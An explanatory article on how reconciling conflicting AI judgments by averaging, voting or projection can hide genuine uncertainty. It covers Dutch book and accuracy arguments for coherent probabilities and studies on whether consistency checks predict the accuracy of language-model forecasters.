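# How enforcing coherence across AI judgments can hide genuine uncertainty

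## What do coherence, agreement and uncertainty mean for AI judgments?

AI systems that forecast events, diagnose patients or grade documents often produce several judgments about one matter, and those judgments often conflict. Many systems therefore include a step that reconciles them before a person sees the result. The step may be an average, a vote, a discussion between models, or training that rewards matching answers. It can raise accuracy, but it can also erase the record of how much the judgments differed, which is sometimes the best available sign that the system had no firm basis for an answer.

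Suppose a clinic's software asks a large language model (a program that generates text after training on very large amounts of it) the same question in two ways: "What is the probability that this infection is bacterial?" and "How likely is it that bacteria caused this infection?" The model returns 0.9 for one wording and 0.3 for the other, and the software shows the doctor the average, 0.6. The doctor would also have seen 0.6 if both wordings had produced it, but that estimate would at least have been stable. Here, rewording the question moved the estimate by 60 percentage points, though nothing about the patient had changed. A doctor who knew this would have good reason to set the software aside and wait for a laboratory culture.

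Wording does affect real models' answers, though usually less dramatically. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the same treatment in a positive and a negative form, for example whether it works or whether it does not work. A separate model judged that the two answers drew the same conclusion from the trials 72.0% of the time. Two answers to the same positive wording matched only 76.2% of the time, so most of the disagreement occurs even without a change in wording, and some of it may be the judging model's error. The change in framing accounts for about four percentage points of disagreement. In multi-turn conversations where the simulated patient kept pressing one view, that gap grew to almost eight points.

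### Three properties that can come apart

A set of judgments is coherent when a single assignment of probabilities to all possible outcomes (a probability distribution) could have produced every judgment in the set. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give a football example. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, then to be coherent it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team cannot win the tournament otherwise. If the second probability is lower, at least one of the two is wrong, and we can know this before the tournament starts. A consistency check compares answers to logically related questions in this way, without knowing the correct answers.

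Samples (separate runs of one model), models or people agree when they give the same answer to the same question. Answers are accurate when they match the world. The 0.9 and the 0.3 disagree, and if we treat them as the output of a single judge, they are also incoherent, because no distribution gives one event two probabilities. Coherence, agreement and accuracy are usually easier to distinguish than in this example, and any of them can occur without the other two.

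One model gives a president a 0.9 chance of re-election and a 0.1 chance of defeat, another gives 0.7 and 0.3, and the president loses. Each model is coherent because its probabilities add up to 1, but the two disagree, and both gave re-election the higher probability.

AI judgments can agree without being coherent. Suppose that ten runs of one model all give a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The runs agree, but the second probability can't be higher than the first, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The two probabilities come from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), which calls this kind of incoherence "the rule rather than the exception" among forecasting systems built on language models. Such systems usually handle each question separately, without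 comparing the answers.

Stable answers are not necessarily good ones, either. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran three models on 608 diagnostic cases, 100 times for each of five prompts. They found no correlation between the stability of the responses and diagnostic accuracy. On real cases of rare disease, Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model, gave the responses whose meaning changed least between prompts. The models are now old, and the measure compared the overall meaning of whole responses, so two responses could count as similar and still name different diseases. The result is only a caution against treating stability as evidence of knowledge.

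A model can also be accurate without the other two, though this is less intuitive. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions in two wordings. It gets questions 1 to 90 right with the first wording and questions 11 to 100 right with the second. Its accuracy is 90% both times, but it has answered both yes and no to 20 of the questions. Something similar happened in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), a test of four systems that answer questions about tissue slides. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that for nine open models, on tasks that include law, medicine and finance, high accuracy on each version of a question did not guarantee the same answer across versions.

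Fluri and colleagues found inconsistent evaluations even in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. They rotated and mirrored boards without pawns, which doesn't change who is winning. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the engine's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of the positions. Large differences occurred but were rare.

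How much agreement we find also depends on what we vary. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked 20 genes from a fixed table of measurements. Repeated runs of one prompt could give nearly the same list, while two similarly worded prompts gave lists that overlapped almost completely for some models and hardly at all for others. The prompts also differed a little in emphasis, so some of the change may be a reasonable response to a slightly different request. Still, anyone who had only repeated one prompt would have thought the list was settled.

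### Scoring a probability

A single event cannot show whether a forecast of 0.7 was right, because the forecast leaves a 0.3 chance that the event will not happen. Evaluators therefore assess many forecasts together, mainly using two measures.

Stated probabilities are calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Let q be the stated probability, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Calibration requires E[Y | q] = q, which means that the average of Y across all cases with the same q equals q.

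The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − Yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated for event i, and Yᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better. Perfect prediction scores 0, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

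Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated and have different Brier scores. Suppose it rains on 120 days out of 400. One forecaster gives a 0.3 chance of rain every day. She is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Another gives a 0.9 chance on 100 days, 90 of which are wet, and a 0.1 chance on the other 300, 30 of which are wet. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his Brier score is better, at 0.09. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a predictor that always reports the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, is calibrated but gives no information about the particular case. So a procedure that pulls forecasts towards their average can leave calibration intact while removing most of the information in the forecasts.

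In the infection case, if the culture shows bacteria, the answers of 0.9 and 0.3 have squared errors of 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25, while the reported 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16. If the culture shows none, the two answers have squared errors of 0.81 and 0.09, which average 0.45, while the reported 0.6 has one of 0.36. Averaging reduces the error by 0.09 in both cases. That is the square of 0.3, the distance of each answer from their mean, and it would be the same if the model knew nothing about infections. The reduction does benefit a clinic that would otherwise have picked one of the wordings at random. But a 0.6 that both wordings had produced would have received the same scores. A developer who looks only at the Brier score of the final number therefore has a reason to average the answers but no reason to keep the originals.

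### Where the doubt comes from

Genuine uncertainty is the doubt that the available evidence warrants. It has two main sources, and a probability such as 0.6 does not distinguish between them. One is chance in the world, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, for which no further context or training would improve on a forecast of 50% heads. The other source is missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, which more information could reduce.

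The same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Hill (2019) describes two urns, each holding 100 balls that are black or white. Somebody has drawn two balls from the first urn, replacing each, and one was black. Somebody has made a million draws from the second in the same way, and half were black. The natural probability that the next ball is black is 1/2 for both urns. Yet a handful of further draws could change the estimate considerably for the first urn, but would hardly change it for the second. A single probability expresses the balance of the evidence but not its weight, a distinction Hill takes from the economist John Maynard Keynes.

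The distinction between chance and missing knowledge is less clear than the labels suggest. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed an unknown probability down to two candidates, 0 and 1. By one established definition, its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum because the two candidates disagree completely, but by another it is close to zero because only two candidates remain. If the learner weights them equally, they average to 0.5, which is also the right forecast for a fair coin. Two answers of 0.9 and 0.3 disagree in the same way, but less strongly.

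The chance of an outcome also depends on what one knows about the case. Dai and colleagues built simulated worlds where the full facts determine every outcome, then wrote memos that reveal only some of those facts. One memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow and limited access to refinancing. Given what the memo reveals, the probability that the company defaults within a year is exactly 0.123. Whether it defaults depends on facts the memo leaves out, so a reader who has learned how this world works should report 0.123 and would be wrong to be more confident in either direction. Outside a simulation, nobody can check a judgment against the exact probability, because each real case shows only what happened.

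A question is ambiguous when competent people can reasonably read or answer it in more than one way. *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology* (Regan, Colyvan and Burgman, 2002) separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty in language, a distinction that also applies to language models. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "When did the series The Office end?", which has one answer for the British series and another for the American one. Averaging the two years would give a wrong answer for both series, and knowing more about television would not show which one the user meant. A model should therefore ask which series the user means, whereas it should hedge or search when it lacks knowledge.

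Disagreement between samples is a poor guide to which of these problems one has. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. Agreement was lowest on the questions with several right answers, where there was little to doubt. For example, a model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War may name the Royalists on one run and the Parliamentarians on the next, and both answers are correct. On the vague versions, the five models rarely asked for clarification. They answered one reading of the question, often consistently, and standard measures of uncertainty were lower than for plain mistakes. The newest of the five models was GPT-4.1, but a smaller check with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 also found that the measures worked less well when a question had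 several answers or was vague.

Even the infection question can be read in two ways. If a bacterial infection has set in after a virus, one wording might lead the model to count it and the other might not. Then 0.9 and 0.3 could both be reasonable answers to different questions, and 0.6 would not answer either of them.

### Where systems impose coherence, and why

Developers make judgments fit together at several points:

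- They adjust forecasts after the fact. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to revise groups of related forecasts, with a penalty for contradictions.
- They pool, which means combining several probability forecasts into one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the system that led this forecasting benchmark in July 2026 collects forecasts from an ensemble of models, and a further model reads the reasoning and writes the final one.
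- They sample one model several times and keep the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency.
- They reward a model during training for giving answers that match one another.
- They have several models debate a case until the models agree.

The motive for enforcing coherence is partly practical. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics whenever the probability of a bacterial cause exceeds 0.5 won't know what to do if given both 0.9 and 0.3. As Yuan and colleagues put it, "mutually contradictory numbers offer little clarity" to someone who has to decide. The theoretical case rests on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that make a person with incoherent probabilities lose whatever happens.

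A contradiction proves an error somewhere, as the World Cup example shows. It may be reasonable to infer that answers without contradictions contain fewer errors if they came out coherent on their own. That inference is much weaker when a procedure has adjusted the answers until they fit, because an average or a vote produces a single answer from bad evidence as readily as from good. For each of these methods, we therefore need to ask when coherence comes from good evidence and when the procedure itself produces it.

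## Why should probabilities be coherent, and what does coherence not guarantee?

The demand for coherence rests on two arguments, each based on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The first is that a person with incoherent probabilities will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The second is that incoherent probabilities are further from the truth than they need to be. People accept the mathematics but disagree about what the theorems assume and how much follows from them.

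### A certain loss

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes an AI system in which one component assigns a probability of 0.6 to a Republican victory and another assigns 0.6 to a Democratic victory. Each number is reasonable by itself, but if exactly one of the two parties will win, no single probability distribution can contain both.

The Dutch book argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces to Frank Ramsey, treats such probabilities as prices for bets. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) gives the example of someone who is 70% confident that it will rain, and who should therefore pay any amount under $7 for a bet that returns $10 if it does. By the same reasoning, the system should accept a price of about 0.60 for a bet that pays 1.00 if the Republicans win, and the same price for a bet on the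 Democrats. A bookmaker who sells it both bets collects 1.20, pays out 1.00 whichever party wins, and keeps 0.20.

If the two probabilities had added up to less than 1, she would have bought both bets instead of selling them. The clinic's software, which gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for the same infection, would lose even more. She could buy a bet from it at 0.30, sell the same bet back at 0.90, and keep 0.60, because the payouts cancel.

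De Finetti's theorem covers any finite list of events. As in the Brier score, pᵢ is the stated probability of event i and Yᵢ is its outcome, 1 or 0. A bettor chooses a stake bᵢ for each event, where a negative stake is a bet against it. Her profit is

Σ bᵢ (Yᵢ − pᵢ)

Her stakes are a Dutch book if this sum is positive in every possible outcome. According to the theorem, a Dutch book exists if and only if the probabilities are incoherent. The first half of the proof shows that coherent probabilities allow no Dutch book. If some distribution produces all the stated probabilities, then Yᵢ averages pᵢ under that distribution, so each term of the sum, and therefore the total profit, averages zero whatever stakes the bettor picks. A profit that averages zero can't be positive in every outcome. The other half, that every incoherent set of probabilities has a Dutch book against it, follows from the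 geometry in the next part.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that this kind of consistency check is complete, meaning that once a model's answers pass, no further test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) therefore scores models by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against them.

A forecasting model doesn't usually bet, though, and Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, raises a deeper objection. A sure loss gives a person a practical reason to change her probabilities, but not the reason connected with truth that we wanted. Some defenders reply that the loss only illustrates the real fault, which is valuing the same prospect differently when it is described differently. Joyce accepts that reading but thinks it still identifies a fault in how the person values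 bets, and doesn't explain what is wrong with the probabilities as a representation of the world.

### A needless error

The second argument meets this objection because it concerns accuracy alone. If the Republicans win, the probabilities 0.6 and 0.6 have squared errors of 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52. If the Democrats win, the total is the same. Had the system given 0.5 to each party, its total error would have been 0.50 whoever won. (These are totals over two questions. The Brier score is an average, so it would be half as large.)

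| Probabilities (Republican, Democrat) | Total squared error if the Republicans win | Total squared error if the Democrats win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |

One forecast dominates another when it has the lower error in every possible outcome, as 0.5 and 0.5 do here. De Finetti proved that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast dominates it. The reason is easiest to see on a graph where each forecast is a point, with the Republicans' probability on the horizontal axis and the Democrats' on the vertical. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). A forecast's total squared error is the square of its distance from the outcome that occurs.

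The coherent forecasts lie on the line segment between the two outcomes, because a probability distribution assigns weights to the outcomes and its forecast is their weighted average. More events add dimensions, but the coherent forecasts are still exactly the weighted averages of the possible outcomes. They form a convex set, which means that every point on the line segment between two coherent forecasts is also a coherent forecast.

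The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the segment, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). Call the original forecast f, the nearest coherent forecast g, and any possible outcome v. Seen from g, the directions to f and to v must be at least 90 degrees apart. If the angle were smaller, a short step from g towards v would bring us closer to f, and because the set is convex that step would end at another coherent forecast. Then g would not have been the nearest. For a triangle with such an angle, Pythagoras's theorem becomes an inequality:

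|f − v|² ≥ |f − g|² + |g − v|²

The left side is the error of the original forecast, and the last term is the error of the coherent one. Replacing f with g, which is called projection, therefore lowers the total error by at least |f − g|² in every outcome. The distance |f − g| is called the residual, and it measures how badly the original probabilities conflicted. In the election, its square is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which equals the drop in error from 0.52 to 0.50.

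The same picture completes the proof about Dutch books. If a bettor uses the coordinates of g − f as her stakes, she profits by at least |f − g|² in every outcome. In the election example, those stakes are −0.1 and −0.1, so she sells equal bets on both parties, as the bookmaker did.

Replacing an incoherent forecast with the nearest coherent one lowers the total squared error by at least the squared residual, and sometimes by more. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, consider a forecast of 0.95 for one event and 0.55 for another that must happen if the first does. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.75 for both. It lowers the error by 0.08, the squared residual, if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if only the second happens.

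Predd and colleagues extended the theorem from squared error to every proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they hold. Under squared error, someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.2425 for stating 0.65. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, stating 0.65 would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so the theorem does not cover that rule. The proof also assumes that the score is continuous and adds up across events. Pruss reports in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* that later work has relaxed the requirement that scores add up.

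The nearest coherent forecast depends on the scoring rule. The clinic's software gave one event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, but a coherent forecast must give it the same probability both times. Under squared error, that probability is the average, 0.6, and the fixed reduction in error that the clinic got from averaging was an instance of this theorem. Under the logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, a formula in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives about 0.66. Each replacement is guaranteed to improve the score used to choose it.

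### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem applies to the total error over a set of questions, so the error on a single question can still rise. If the Republicans win, lowering their probability from 0.6 to 0.5 increases the squared error on that question from 0.16 to 0.25. The total falls only because the error on the other question drops from 0.36 to 0.25. For a user who asked only about the Republicans, the original answer would have been more accurate.

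The theorem also doesn't show that coherent forecasts are better in general. The pair (0.9, 0.1) is coherent, but its error is three times that of (0.6, 0.6) if the Democrats win. Only coherent forecasts that give the Republicans a probability between about 0.49 and 0.51 are sure to beat (0.6, 0.6). Predd and colleagues also proved that no coherent forecast dominates another, so the theorem gives no basis for choosing between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), which is most of what we want from a forecaster.

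The extreme case is a coherent dogmatist, such as the forecaster Andrews and Sarkar imagine, who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. This forecaster's answers all follow from one story, so they never conflict and would pass a consistency check. In the election, a dogmatist who is certain of a Republican victory has a total error of 2, the largest possible, if the Democrats win. The incoherent system would fail the check, but its error never exceeds 0.52. Yet no forecast dominates the dogmatist's, because the dogmatist's error would be 0 if the Republicans won.

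Projection also discards information. The pairs (0.9, 0.9), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.1) all have (0.5, 0.5) as their nearest coherent forecast. For (0.9, 0.9), projection reduces the total error from 0.82 to 0.50 whichever result occurs, an improvement 16 times as large as for (0.6, 0.6). But a system that assigns 90% to each of two opposite results also gives us much more reason to distrust it. The guaranteed improvement is therefore largest when the original numbers give the most reason for distrust, and the final 0.5 hides that warning, as the clinic's 0.6 did.

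Finally, the theorem assumes that the stated logical relations hold for the outcomes as recorded. Suppose a company announces a product in June and starts selling it in July. One forecasting question is whether it will launch before July, another is whether it will launch in July or later, and different people record the answers. If one counts the announcement as the launch and the other counts the start of sales, both record yes. Projecting the forecast (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) then raises the total error from 0.32 to 0.50. Kotawala states that projection lowers the expected error if the true probabilities of the recorded outcomes satisfy the assumed relations, and can raise it if they do not. Ambiguity creates the same problem, as when the clinic's two wordings refer to slightly different infections.

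### Should limited reasoners be coherent at all?

Full coherence is a demanding standard because it requires certainty about every logical truth, however complicated. Pettigrew gives the example of a first-year logic student who has to work out whether a formula is always true. She is unsure until she fills in the truth table, and it would be odd to call her irrational for that.

Both classical arguments compare forecasts across all possible outcomes, so their conclusions depend on which outcomes count as possible. Ian Hacking made this point about Dutch books in 1967, and Pettigrew extends it to accuracy. On their view, an outcome counts as possible if the person has not yet ruled it out by observation or reasoning, even if it is logically impossible and she has not noticed.

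Coherence restricts a person's probabilities more as she recognizes more logical relations between statements. Suppose she assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 to three statements, A, B and C. C means "A or B", but she hasn't noticed this. As far as she knows, any of the eight combinations of true and false could occur, so no set of bets would guarantee her a loss. Once she sees what C means, only four combinations remain. If she keeps her probabilities for A and B, she must now give C at least 0.4 and at most 0.7. If she then learns that A and B cannot both be true, she must give C exactly 0.7.

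This does not excuse every contradiction. Pettigrew draws on a theorem about the value of information that the statistician I. J. Good published, also in 1967. It shows that information never lowers the expected value of a decision if obtaining it takes no resources. Logical facts are information too, so working one out is worthwhile when the expected benefit outweighs the time and effort required. A reasoner with unlimited time and memory would have no excuse for stopping, so full coherence remains the standard for it. Limited resources also don't excuse a system that gives 0.6 to each of two opposite results, since checking takes a single addition. They are a better excuse when a system has thousands of forecasts whose logical connections nobody has written down.

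Coherence can also conflict with accuracy. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* compares simple rules for judging which of two cities is larger. One rule goes through clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city has an airport, and stops at the first clue that favours either city. Its judgments never form a cycle, but a single clue can outweigh all the others together. A more careful rule stops only when one city is two clues ahead. That rule can judge A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A, and no probability distribution makes all three certain. The argument that the more careful rule is more accurate relies on evidence from similar methods rather than a direct test, so the example shows how the conflict can arise but not how often it does.

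Mathematical work on limited reasoners also allows coherence to develop late. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) studies algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities act as prices in a market that opens every day, where computer programs trade at those prices. The central requirement is that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If a price swung between two levels forever, a program could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must eventually settle. If the price of a provable statement settled below 1, a program could profit by buying it day after day, so that price must approach 1.

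In the limit, the prices form a coherent distribution. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on these algorithms, explains that, for example, no statement ends up more probable than one it implies. On any given day, however, the prices can still contradict one another. Garrabrant and colleagues put less weight on eventual coherence, which an earlier algorithm by Abram Demski also achieves, than on the probabilities becoming reasonable in good time, ahead of the slower process that produces the proofs. Forcing the prices to be coherent on the first day would not give them this advantage.

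Even so, a reasoner who can't reach full coherence may gain by moving towards it. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, the philosopher Julia Staffel argues that any incoherent set of probabilities can be moved slightly towards coherence in a way that is sure to make it more accurate and less open to Dutch books. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, thinks the argument needs only a small adjustment. In the election, moving from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.55, 0.55) reduces the total error from 0.52 to 0.505 and halves the bookmaker's profit.

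However, a smaller residual is not an improvement in itself, because the direction of the change matters. The pair (0.9, 0.15) is also closer to coherence than (0.6, 0.6), since its probabilities add up to 1.05 instead of 1.2, but its total error is about 1.53 if the Democrats win. Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* raises the related objection that comparisons between two incoherent reasoners depend too much on luck.

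The guaranteed gain can also be small. Full projection reduces the system's total error from 0.52 to 0.50, or by about 4%. The remaining error comes from not knowing who will win, and only evidence about the election can reduce it.

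## Do more consistent models give more accurate answers?

Projection is sure to make an incoherent set of forecasts a little more accurate. Coherence would be far more useful if we could also use it to identify good forecasters before the outcomes are known. We can't score a forecast about the 2035 US Senate until 2035, but we can ask a model today for the probability that women will hold over half the seats, ask separately for the probability that they won't, and check whether the two add up to 1. If models that do well on such checks also forecast well, a consistency score could stand in for a Brier score until the outcome is known.

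### Scoring forecasts before the outcomes are known

Fluri and colleagues proposed consistency checks in 2023 for cases where nobody can grade the answers directly. A judge who denies bail, for example, never finds out whether the suspect would have committed another crime. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects, then made the criminal records better or worse and asked again. For 78 suspects, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. At least one decision in each pair must be wrong under any sensible bail policy.

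They also gave forecasting questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and the stronger GPT-4. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, but they were off by more than 0.2 in 52.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4. On questions that tested Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, serious violations fell only from 68.6% to 58.8%. Consistency seemed to improve with general ability, but the study could not compare consistency with accuracy because the events had not happened yet.

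In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) compared language models' consistency with their accuracy. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that they generated from news articles. All the questions were about events after the models' training data ended, with outcomes the researchers could look up.

To measure how badly two forecasts conflict, they calculate what a trader could earn from them. The forecasts serve as opening prices in a market with an automated dealer. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to r earns log(r/p) if the event happens and log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it does not. Suppose a model gives an event the probability p and its negation the probability q. The trader moves the two prices to r and 1 − r, which are coherent, and earns

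log(r/p) + log(r/(1 − q)) if the event happens,

log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) + log((1 − r)/q) if it does not.

The largest guaranteed profit comes from the r that makes these two amounts equal. It is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If p and q add up to 1, the sum inside the logarithm is 1 and the profit is 0. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least that high. The election forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 give about 0.04. The measure is stricter for forecasts near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are off from a total of 1 by 0.1, just like 0.5 and 0.6, but the trader earns more than five times as much from them.

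The researchers applied the same idea to ten checks. The table shows how strongly the trader's profit on each check correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means that more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last column shows whether someone who answers 50% to every question would pass the check.

| Check | What must hold | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions | Does a constant 50% pass? |
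|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(A in other words) | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| AndOr | p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| And | p(A and B) is at most the smaller of p(A) and p(B), and at least p(A) + p(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | p(A or B) is at least the larger of p(A) and p(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
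| But | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Cond | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| CondCond | p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B) = p(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| ExpEvidence | p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × p(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |

The conditional probability check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. Negation, the simplest check, predicted it moderately on the market questions, but on the news questions, models that were more consistent on negation tended to be less accurate. For all ten checks together, the correlations with the Brier score were 0.62 on the market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The models' error rates on college-level exam questions had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency was a slightly better guide to forecasting accuracy than a general test of knowledge.

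These figures come from eight models that are now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview. The data points are few, and they aren't independent because most of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to better models being better at both tasks. The simplest checks may also be less informative about newer models. In *Latent Coherence* (2026), seven frontier models gave probabilities for the possible states of a hidden factor, and for every model the median sum of these probabilities was within 0.02 of 1.

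### The forecaster who always says 50%

A forecaster can pass seven of the ten checks without any knowledge of the world by answering 50% to every question. Its probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 100%, and it gives the same answer to two wordings of one question. If A implies B, it gives both the same probability, so p(A) is not higher than p(B).

A forecaster that always answers 0.5 fails only the checks where probabilities have to multiply or where the parts of an event have to add up to the whole. If A has a probability of 0.5, and B has a probability of 0.5 given A, then the probability of both is 0.25, but this forecaster still says 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks it fails are also the three with the highest correlations, which may not be a coincidence. A weak model that hedges by staying near 50% will do well on negation and badly on the Brier score,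 which could help explain the correlation of −0.36.

Paleka and colleagues give the constant forecaster as an example of a bad forecaster that could pass a single check, and they expect that passing many different checks is hard "without a consistent world model". But a consistent world model can still be a poor one. A forecaster who treats every basic question as an independent toss of a fair coin would answer 0.5 to each, 0.25 to "A and B", 0.75 to "A or B", and 0.5 to "B given A". These answers pass all ten checks, even though the forecaster knows nothing about the events in question. More checks make cheating harder, but they test only whether the probabilities are consistent with each other.

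### The best possible bet against a model

A list of ten checks can also miss contradictions that involve many answers at once. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this by searching over every possible combination of bets. Their questions concern a stock's return the next day, divided by the standard deviation of its recent returns. This ratio falls into one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or above 1. The ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. For each event, the model receives the last 60 returns in a separate session and gives a probability, as if 14 users had each asked one question.

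A computer then looks for the bets that earn the most in the worst case, with total stakes of at most 1. Because the profit in each outcome is a weighted sum of the stakes, this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to the range from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to the two together, although the parts add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who stakes a third on each part and a third against the whole gains a third of the difference, about 0.0111, wherever the return falls. The smallest change that makes the probabilities add up is also 0.0111, with each part raised by that amount and the whole lowered by it.

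Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 100 combinations of stock and day. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, which is almost 100 times higher. The Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Still, ranking the models by guaranteed profit gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

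This is the strongest evidence that consistent models are accurate, but the subject of the questions probably strengthens the link. Next-day returns are close to unpredictable. If scaled returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew nothing about the stock and simply gave each event its usual frequency would have a Brier score of about 0.205. All 15 models score close to that. They probably differ less in what they know about stocks than in how closely their answers match the usual frequencies, and straying from those frequencies makes answers both incoherent and inaccurate. De Finetti's theorem also guarantees part of the link. A model with Mistral Small's average profit could lower its Brier score by at least 0.003 through projection alone, and the best and worst models differ by only 0.019. In a field where some forecasters know much more than others, coherence might explain less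 of the difference in accuracy.

Memorized outcomes could also strengthen the correlation. The returns date from August to December 2025, and some of the models were trained on data from after that period. A model that had memorized the outcomes would be accurate and coherent. Andrews and Sarkar note this problem for the accuracy scores. The problem does not affect GPT-OSS-120B, which was released before the period began.

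Further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B show how much its coherence depends on the prompt. The researchers added a note from the person asking, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or "I'm feeling really optimistic about this." Most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent, and the worst raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Revealing the company's name or a recent headline also made the answers less coherent, although a headline might well contain useful information. Asking for all 14 probabilities in a single query removed almost all the incoherence, although it gave the model no new information about the stock. Random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, since 95% of the answers were identical across five runs. A developer can therefore improve a model's consistency score considerably by changing only how the questions are asked.

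The link is weaker on other tasks. *JevBench* (2026) tested 21 decision models, which return probabilities for a list of options instead of free text, and found a rank correlation of 0.64 between coherence and accuracy. The three most accurate models ranked seventh, tenth and fifteenth on coherence. In one pair of models trained to imitate the same larger model, the much smaller one scored higher on coherence (69.6 against 64.1) but gave the right answer 55.8% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the other. *JevBench* notes that a model can be coherent by ignoring its input.

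### Consistent models that make more mistakes

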